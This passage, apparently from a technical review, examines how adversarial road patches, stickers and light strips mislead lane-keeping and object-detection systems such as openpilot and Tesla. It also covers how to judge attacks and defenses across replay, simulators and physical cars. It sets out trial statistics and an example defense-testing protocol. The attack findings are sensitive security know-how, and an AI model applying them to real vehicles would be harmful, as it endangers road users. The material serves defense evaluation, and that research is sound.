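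*AdROD* (2026) tested a defense for object detectors on a private road, using a stop sign with a printed patch attached. The defense ran extra versions of the detector when needed to recover the sign. It added only about 3% to the running time while the patch was too far away to have any effect. The paper also tested the defense in a complete loop of perception and control.

| Study | Defense | Most realistic test of the defense | Attack adapted to the defense? |
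|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Backup controller | openpilot in a closed-loop simulator | No |
| Chen and colleagues | Image filters, openpilot's distance estimate | Recorded frames, open loop | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Retrained lane detector | Rendered images | No attacker |
| Sun and colleagues | Filter that smooths areas of strong contrast | Closed-loop simulator, 14 routes | No |
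| *AdROD* | Extra object detectors | Printed patch outdoors; separate control-loop test | No, existing patch attack outdoors |

Sun and colleagues' attack adapts to the victim's movements, but they did not redesign it for the filter. They had optimized it to work against varied backgrounds, which seems to have been enough for it to withstand filtering. After filtering, the contrast within the patch was still about ten times that of its surroundings.

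### How many trials are enough

Even a perfect result in a small test leaves much uncertainty. If a defense has a true failure rate $p$, the chance of no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The upper end of the usual 95% confidence interval is the rate at which this chance falls to 2.5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.025^{1/n}.$$

For ten trials, this gives 31%, so ten defended drives without a failure are compatible with a defense that fails almost one time in three. By the same calculation, an attack that succeeds in all ten trials, as in the drives with the Camry, could have a true success rate as low as 69%.

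| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still compatible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 31% |
| 36 | 10% |
| 72 | 5% |
| 100 | 3.6% |
| 368 | 1% |

A small test can show clearly that an attack has some effect, even if the attack's exact success rate remains uncertain. The Camry had a collision in all ten drives with the attack and in none of the ten without it. If the ten collisions had fallen at random among the 20 drives, this result would occur only about once in 185,000 times.

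For attack-free driving, the number of hours matters more than the number of drives. After $T$ hours without a lane departure, the true rate could still be as high as about $3.7/T$ per hour. Even after 33 hours, the length of the comma2k19 dataset, it could still be about one departure every nine hours.

All these figures assume independent trials. If the runs in LGSVL had been independent, 100 successes in 100 runs would have put the attack's true success rate above 96%, but the runs were nearly identical. In a deterministic simulator, 100 identical runs give no more information than one, and one success only shows that the rate is above 2.5%.

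Most tests lie between these extremes. If a test has $m$ runs on each road and the correlation between runs on the same road is $\rho$, a rough estimate of the effective number of trials is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

With ten runs on each of ten roads and a correlation of 0.5 between runs on the same road, the 100 runs give about as much information as 18 independent ones. If all of them succeed, the lower bound on the success rate is 81%, rather than the 96% that 100 independent runs would give. Researchers therefore learn more by adding roads and patches than by repeating the same drive.

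An average over many roads can also mislead because an attacker can choose the road. A defense that fails on 5% of roads may fail every time on those roads. Test results should therefore list the outcome for each road.

### An example protocol

Suppose a car maker wants to test a patch eraser, a hypothetical filter that finds large areas of unusual texture on the road and replaces them with plain asphalt before the frame reaches the lane detector. The eraser could miss a patch, remove real lane paint or run too slowly.

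Before the first run, the test team decides on the software version, the eraser's settings and the pass criteria, and doesn't change them afterwards. It randomly selects 120 recorded stretches of road that the developers did not use, at least 40 of which contain repairs, tar marks or hard shadows. The car counts as having left its lane if it touches a lane line, which the team determines from the actual widths of the car and the lane. An attack succeeds only if it makes the car leave its lane in the direction the attacker intended within 2.5 s.

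| Step | Test | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No eraser, no attack | The car stays in its lane; the team replaces any road where it does not |
| 2 | No eraser, original attack | The attack succeeds on at least 108 of 120 roads, or it is too weak for the test |
| 3 | Eraser on, no attack | The car leaves its lane on at most 1 of 120 roads |
| 4 | Eraser on, 100 hours of ordinary video | The eraser never removes real lane paint for longer than 0.25 s |
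| 5 | Speed on the car's own computer, one hour | At most 72 of 72,000 frames take longer than 50 ms, and never two in a row |
| 6 | Eraser on, original attack | The attack succeeds on at most 5 of 120 roads |
| 7 | Eraser on, adaptive attack | The attack succeeds on at most 5 of 120 roads |
| 8 | Eraser on, printed patches on a closed track | The car never leaves its lane |

Steps 1 to 3, 6 and 7 use motion-model replay. The team also runs the eraser on equally warped frames without a patch, in case the warping itself affects the eraser. With one failure in step 3, the upper bound on the failure rate would still be below 5%. With five successful attacks in step 7, the upper bound on the attack success rate would still be below 10%. A stricter car maker could set lower limits, but would need to test more roads to show that the defense meets them.

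For step 7, a separate team receives the eraser's code and at least as much computing time per road as the original attack used. The team attacks to the left and to the right, starts each search from ten different patterns, and also tries patches with soft edges and simple drawn lines. If any attempt works, the eraser fails on that road.

The attackers also have to show that their search works. They repeat it without limits on brightness and with permission to cover the real lane lines. Such an attack should succeed almost everywhere. If it doesn't, the search is probably faulty, and a low success rate in step 7 would be little evidence that the defense works.

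In step 8, the team prints the three adaptive patches that pushed the car farthest toward the lane edge or past it, and drives over each one 12 times from different starting positions. These 36 drives share one track and three patches, so they can reveal a problem but can't show that the failure rate is below 10%.

In a hypothetical test, the car stays in its lane on all 120 roads in step 3, and the original attack succeeds on only two roads in step 6. If the test ended there, the team would conclude that the eraser stops 98% of attacks. But in step 7, the attackers discover that the eraser misses patches with soft edges, and they succeed on 31 roads, or 26%, so the eraser fails the test. If its developers then fix the problem, the team has to select 120 new roads, because the developers have learned from the old ones.

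## How well results carry over between test settings

The dirty road patch did well in every test that Sato and colleagues ran, from replay to the drives with the Camry. But the tests used different patches and partly different software, and measured different outcomes.

| Test | Patch length | openpilot version | Speed | Outcome measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion-model replay | 24 to 36 m | 0.7.0 | Speed limit of the recorded road | Deviation of 0.735 m or 0.285 m within 2.5 s |
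| LGSVL simulator | 70 m | 0.6.6 | 65 and 45 mph | Collision with a barrier or truck |
| Miniature road | 12 m at full scale | Probably 0.7.0 | None, fixed camera | Requested steering angle |
| Trace injection in the Camry | No patch on the road | Not reported | 28 mph | Collision with cardboard boxes |

The matching results therefore support separate steps of an attack, but no single patch went through all four tests. Sato and colleagues acknowledge that they never drove a real car over a full-size patch.

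If five such steps separated the recorded video from the road, and each independently preserved the attack in 90% of cases, the attack would work on the road in only 59% of cases. Only some of the differences in the table favor the attacker. The 70 m patch made the simulator test easier for the attacker, but openpilot 0.6.6 was the hardest of the three attacked versions to fool, and the Camry's low speed slowed the swerve.

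### From fixed frames to a moving car

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018), Codevilla, López and colleagues measured how well a network's errors on recorded frames predict how well it drives. They trained 45 networks to steer a car in CARLA, varying the training data, network size and training method. They calculated each network's average steering error on recorded frames, then tested it on 25 trips through an unfamiliar town in unfamiliar weather.

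When networks were tested on recordings from one forward-facing camera, the correlation between squared steering error and the share of completed trips was only 0.39 (ignoring the sign) among the half with the smallest errors. Leaving out the other networks narrows the range of errors, which tends to lower a correlation, but developers usually have to choose between good networks anyway.

Two of the networks had similar errors on the recorded frames, yet one crashed on every trip and the other completed most of its trips. The one that crashed made a large steering error in a turn, which hardly affected its average. An attacker looks for errors of this kind, so an average over a long recording is a poor test of whether an attack works.

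The correlation rose to 0.54 when the researchers disturbed the recording car's steering so that it wandered and recovered. With two extra cameras pointing 30° to the left and right, it reached 0.77. Both changes add views that a well-driven car with a single camera would rarely record.

*A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020) explains that a network that imitates a human driver learns from situations the human caused, but on the road it must handle situations caused by its own steering. Motion-model replay also supplies views from the off-center positions that this steering can lead to, so it should predict a car's behavior better than plain replay does.

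Codevilla and colleagues also improved the prediction without new recordings. Using the absolute error instead of the squared error raised the correlation to 0.61, and checking only whether the network chose left, right or straight ahead raised it to 0.65. Adding up the errors over several frames did not help, even though a steady error to one side carries a car out of its lane.

Ul Haq and colleagues compared pass and fail results instead of correlations. They ran three steering networks through 90 scenarios in the PreScan simulator, once on fixed frames and once with the network driving. The limits for passing were again an average steering error of 2.5° on fixed frames and a deviation of about a meter when driving.

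| Network | Passed on fixed frames | Of these, failed when driving | Failed on fixed frames | Of these, failed when driving | Failed when driving, all 90 scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 53 | 40 (75%) | 37 | 36 | 84% |
| Chauffeur | 75 | 57 (76%) | 15 | 15 | 80% |
| Komanda | 66 | 53 (80%) | 24 | 23 | 84% |

The fixed-frame and driving tests disagreed in 46% of scenarios for Autumn, 63% for Chauffeur and 60% for Komanda. Passing on fixed frames was a poor predictor of passing the driving test. Autumn failed 75% of driving tests in scenarios it had passed on fixed frames, compared with 84% of driving tests overall. Failing on fixed frames predicted the driving result much better, since 74 of the 76 such cases also ended in a driving failure. In the two exceptions, the road was too short for the car to drift any farther.

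The limit of 2.5° may explain part of the disagreement. Ul Haq and colleagues chose it to match a deviation of one meter at 30 km/h in 2.7 s. That match holds only if the car's heading is off by a constant 2.5°, so that it ends up 0.98 m to the side after traveling 22.5 m. A steering error keeps turning the car, so the heading error grows with every meter. If the front wheels stay 2.5° off the whole time, the bicycle model gives a deviation of about 4.2 m with the RAV4's wheelbase. Real errors partly cancel out, but the limit still looks lenient. The researchers report that halving it changes the counts but the two tests still often disagree.

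They also searched for rules to predict when a test on fixed frames would be enough, describing each scenario by 32 attributes, such as road shape and weather. After more than 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation, no rule predicted agreement with more than 71% accuracy.

A large error on fixed frames suggests that a road attack may succeed only if the error lasts over many frames. The errors in this study were averages over a whole drive, so a large average usually meant a sustained error.

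Even for ordinary driving, it is still unclear whether the usual tests on recorded data reflect performance on the road, according to *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025). The paper proposes a new score that needs only recorded data. Before using such a score to test attacks, researchers would have to show that it also predicts driving performance when a patch is in view.

### From replay to a simulator

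Sato and colleagues attacked openpilot 0.6.6 in both replay and LGSVL, so at least the lane detector is the same in both settings. In replay, successful attacks on this version took 0.94 s on average to push the car to the lane line. In LGSVL, the collisions came after 0.97 s on the highway and 1.36 s on the local road.

The local-road time looks much longer because the car had to go well past the lane line to hit the truck. If the deviation grew with the cube of time, the car reached the line after

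$$1.36 \times \left(\frac{0.285}{0.55}\right)^{1/3} \approx 1.09\ \text{s}.$$

The same correction gives 0.96 s for the highway. The average of the two is 1.03 s, about a tenth longer than in replay.

The two results agree closely for such different car models, though the roads and patch lengths differed and the timing may not have started at the same point. This suggests that the simple bicycle model does not greatly exaggerate the swerve compared with Unity's physics engine. But both tests leave out the delay of a real steering motor, so both could show the car swerving too quickly.

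### From one simulator to another

A failure in one simulator may come from the simulator itself. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020) repeated tests of a driver-assistance system in two physics-based simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, to see how much the choice of simulator affects the result. It found that the two simulators do not behave identically.

*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) searched for failures in several simulators at once. This was more effective than searching in one simulator at finding failures on which the simulators agreed. The Udacity simulator produced many failures that the others did not reproduce. The study recommends repeating at least the final failures in a second simulator.

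A second simulator can help confirm that a failure is real, as a made-up example shows. Suppose half of the suspected failures are real, and a simulator reproduces 95% of the real ones but also 30% of the others. A failure that appears in one simulator then has a 76% chance of being real. If it also appears in a second simulator of the same quality, the chance rises to 91%.

This calculation assumes that the simulators' errors are independent. But two game engines may both render the road too cleanly, and two simulator bridges may both leave out latency. An attack that benefits from a shared flaw would succeed in both simulators.

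*Two is Better Than One* tested whether two general-purpose simulators could predict the failures of a lane-keeping network in a digital twin. The researchers combined the simulators' results by giving priority to failures on which both agreed. The pair predicted the failures better than either simulator alone. But the digital twin is also a simulator, so this result does not show how well the pair would predict a physical car's failures.

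All these studies looked for ordinary driving failures. A road patch depends more than those failures do on how the simulator renders shades of gray, so its results could differ more between simulators. A relatively easy way to test this would be to run one patch in two renderers, with a separate color mapping for each.

### From an image file to paper and asphalt

The paper road provides one clean comparison between a digital patch and a printed one. With the same design and camera position, the requested steering angles differed by only 1.1°. For the other camera positions and lighting conditions, Sato and colleagues report only the angle with the printed patch, which shows that the patch keeps working but not how closely it matches its digital version.

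The paper patch was also much shorter than most of the patches used in replay. In the first frame, this matters less than it seems, because the nearest part of a patch takes up most of its area in the image. On a flat road, a strip at distance $Z$ appears with a width proportional to $1/Z$ and a height proportional to $1/Z^2$. For a patch that begins 7 m ahead of the camera, the first 12 m therefore fill

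$$\frac{1/7^2 - 1/19^2}{1/7^2 - 1/43^2} \approx 89\%$$

of the area that a 36 m patch takes up.

But a car at 65 mph passes those 12 m before it reaches the highway threshold. From then on, the camera sees only the remaining 24 m, which the paper road did not include. Testing that part would have required another 2 m of paper and a camera that moves along the road.

Going from miniature to full size is an even larger change, and nobody seems to have tried it with the dirty road patch. The strips of light in *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* worked at both sizes, which is encouraging for miniature tests of bright, simple shapes. Gray stains are more sensitive to printing, focus and glare, so their results might carry over less well.

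### From a simulated car to a physical one

The simulation used the parameters of a RAV4, but the same recorded lane detector output also steered a real Camry into the boxes in all 10 drives. The attack therefore did not depend on the exact vehicle model, at least at 28 mph.

The real drives varied much more than the nearly identical simulated ones, so a single simulated path can fail to show this variation. The Camry hit the boxes sometimes with its front and sometimes with its side. Sato and colleagues attribute the variation to randomness in the car's control and to differences in when openpilot engaged and when the attack began.

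*Mind the Gap!* compared simulated and physical driving in far more runs, though with a 1:16-scale car at no more than 5 km/h. The researchers built a virtual copy of an 11 m indoor track and matched the camera's height, field of view and frame rate. They tested three lane-keeping networks in both environments.

Without disturbances, the steering angles matched, but the car's position in the lane differed for all three networks, with effect sizes ranging from negligible to large. The physical car drove less smoothly and corrected its steering more often. Possible reasons include noisier images and the delay between a steering command and the wheels' response.

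This result affects how to interpret the paper-road test. That test compared only steering angles, and two setups can produce matching angles but still put the car in different places.

The researchers then disturbed the camera images in 642 one-lap runs. In most runs, they degraded the images with effects such as noise, blur or fog. In the rest, they added an attack pattern designed to steer the car in one direction. The table shows how often the car left the track, even if it recovered later.

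| Network | Damaged images, simulator | Damaged images, physical car | Attack, simulator | Attack, physical car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 57 of 95 | 66 of 95 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Chauffeur | 63 of 95 | 68 of 95 | 8 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Epoch | 77 of 95 | 72 of 95 | 12 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Total | 197 of 285 (69%) | 206 of 285 (72%) | 32 of 36 (89%) | 22 of 36 (61%) |

For damaged images, overall failure rates were nearly the same in simulation and on the physical car, where Epoch even failed slightly less often. The largest gap came from changes to brightness, contrast or saturation, which caused failures in 27 of 45 simulated runs and 38 of 45 physical ones. A simulator may therefore underestimate how often lighting changes cause failures. Lighting is also a difficult part of testing a road patch.

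The attacks lost much more of their effect on the physical car, and nearly all of this loss came from Chauffeur. The researchers suggest that noise and variation in real images make an attack less effective. However, they had trained separate networks on simulated and real images. The two versions of Chauffeur may have learned different things, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the environment.

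The attack was also digital in both cases. Software on the physical car added the pattern to each camera image, so printing, sunlight and changes in viewing angle did not affect the pattern. A printed attack has to work despite all three, but it can use much stronger contrast than a faint pattern that covers the whole image.

Simulated images were less of a problem in the study by Ul Haq and colleagues. They matched 92 simulated drives to stretches of a real recording with similar steering and compared the networks' errors. The errors differed by at most 2.5° in about 96% of the pairs for Autumn and 97% for Komanda, but in only 66% for Chauffeur, which did worse on simulated images. Chauffeur may have adapted too closely to the texture of real photographs. Researchers should therefore check that a network works normally in a simulator before testing attacks on it there.

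### Short stickers and long drawn lines

Two results seem to contradict each other. A row of stickers less than 5 m long led a Tesla into the oncoming lane, but a line drawn within a 12 m patch area pushed openpilot out of its lane in only 2.5% of scenarios, even though the line was the best of nearly 800 possible lines in each.

The most likely explanation is that the Tesla was crossing an intersection with no lane lines, so the stickers gave the detector the only line to follow. On a marked road, a false line has to compete with two real ones, and openpilot 0.7.0 also gave weight to its predicted driving path and kept information from earlier frames.

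Tests by Tencent Keen Security Lab on one car and software version offer some support for the idea that real lane markings make the system harder to mislead. The lab needed conspicuous patches to hide a real line, but only small stickers to create a false one where the real lines stopped. The comparison is imperfect because hiding a line is a different task from adding one.

The lane detector may also matter. In Sato and Chen's replay tests on marked highways, a drawn line pushed the car using LaneATT off course in 90% of cases, so real lane lines do not protect every detector. Tesla and openpilot also process the detected lines differently. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time by testing openpilot with stickers at an intersection without lane lines and a Tesla with the same stickers on a marked road.

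### From one openpilot version to another

Sato and colleagues ran the cleanest transfer test, keeping the same recorded roads and changing only the lane detector. They swapped patches between three openpilot models, and on average 63% of the attacks still worked.

The three models were quite different. The one in version 0.5.9 had 49 layers and 1.6 million adjustable parameters, while the one in 0.6.6 had 124 layers and 4.2 million. The older model also used a simpler method to carry information between frames. But all three came from the same company and produced the same kind of output, so 63% may be too high an estimate for transfer to another manufacturer's system.

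Openpilot was the only production system Sato and colleagues could test, because no other had public code. They argue that neural networks are generally vulnerable to such attacks, so other systems built on them should be vulnerable too, at least in principle. This is a reasonable argument that a suitable patch exists for a Tesla, but it does not show that a patch made for openpilot would work on a Tesla, or that an attacker could find the right patch without access to Tesla's software.

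### How openpilot uses lane lines now

Whether the results carry over to current openpilot versions is harder to judge, because comma.ai's newer driving models steer without the detected lane lines, which the system only displays. The success rates measured on version 0.7.0 therefore don't apply to current versions. A patch made for the old version may still work, because a stain that looks like a curving lane could also affect the new model's planned path. Researchers could check this fairly easily by replaying the 80 scenarios with a current version.

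The new design could still be unsafe even if the old patches fail against it, because an attacker could optimize new patches to bend the planned path directly. This might be easier than attacking the old design, since the path no longer depends on fitted lane lines that have to bend along with it. But the new model may also use other cues that a patch cannot change, such as the edge of the road or the traffic ahead. Finding out which effect is stronger would require testing new attacks designed for this model.

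There is some evidence that newer versions can misread the road surface. The strips of light on the miniature road misled openpilot 0.9.5, which was released well after the change.

The new design also changes how researchers must test. Bent lane lines on the screen are no longer evidence that the car would turn. For trace injection, researchers have to substitute the recording for the planned path rather than for the lane lines, much as Chen and colleagues altered the planned path in openpilot 0.9.7. Failures are also harder to explain. Tampuu and colleagues point out that engineers can trace an error in a modular system to the module that caused it, while a single network has few intermediate results to inspect.

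### An analogy from object detection

Attacks on object detectors provide a useful comparison, although detecting objects is a different task from finding a lane. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang et al., 2023) tests whether attacks that hide objects from a detector still cause collisions or traffic violations when the rest of the driving system is running. Many authors cite this study in favor of closed-loop tests.

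None of the representative earlier attacks that researchers tested affected the driving system as a whole. The researchers blame the attacks' design, which ignored how the rest of the system behaves. When they included a model of the system in the design, the attacks became much more effective.

The same happened with the dirty road patch, which worked far better in replay than patterns optimized for a single frame. In both tasks, an attack proved weak in a closed-loop test, and another attack that took the system's behavior into account then recovered much of the lost effect.

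Attacks on lane centering may lose less of their effect in a complete system than attacks on object detectors do. A car may need to recognize a stop sign only a few times as it approaches, and tracking software can fill in the frames in which the detector misses it. Lane centering uses the detected path in every frame, so a run of misread frames directly changes the car's position.

### Simulators as a screening tool

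The strongest argument for simulators is that researchers can use them to eliminate weak attacks before printing a patch or renting a test track. In *Mind the Gap!*, all 22 attacks that worked on the physical car had also worked in the simulator, so discarding the attacks that failed in simulation would not have excluded any that worked on the car.

This is a weak test of using a simulator to screen attacks before physical tests, because only four of the 36 attacks failed in the simulator, all of them against Chauffeur. Ten of the other 32 then failed on the physical car. Screening would have avoided only four physical tests and let through 10 attacks that later failed, but it would not have ruled out any attack that worked on the car.

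Screening works less well for ordinary disturbances such as changes in brightness, and a system that copes with them in simulation still needs physical tests. *Mind the Gap!* suggests using the network's uncertainty to choose these tests. Researchers could avoid about half of them by skipping the physical test whenever the simulated drive succeeded and the network was fairly certain.

Simulators are also good for comparisons in which only one thing changes. They can run the same road with and without the patch, at three speeds, or with two software versions. An error in the simulated tires or lighting affects all the runs being compared, so the difference between their success rates is often more reliable than the rates themselves.

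The success rate is a poor estimate of the danger on real roads because it applies only to a car that is already approaching a suitable patch with the targeted software switched on. Estimating how many cars would leave their lane also requires knowing how often attackers lay such patches, how many passing cars use that software and how often drivers intervene. Estimating the number of crashes further requires the chance that a car leaving its lane hits something.

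Some of these unknowns matter more than the success rate. Suppose that 1,000 cars an hour pass a patch, one in 200 of them steers with the targeted version and no driver intervenes. An attack that succeeds 97.5% of the time would then cause about five lane departures an hour, and one that succeeds 60% of the time would cause three. If only one car in 2,000 uses that version, even the more successful attack would cause only about one departure every two hours. The numbers in this example are invented, and simulators cannot supply the real ones.
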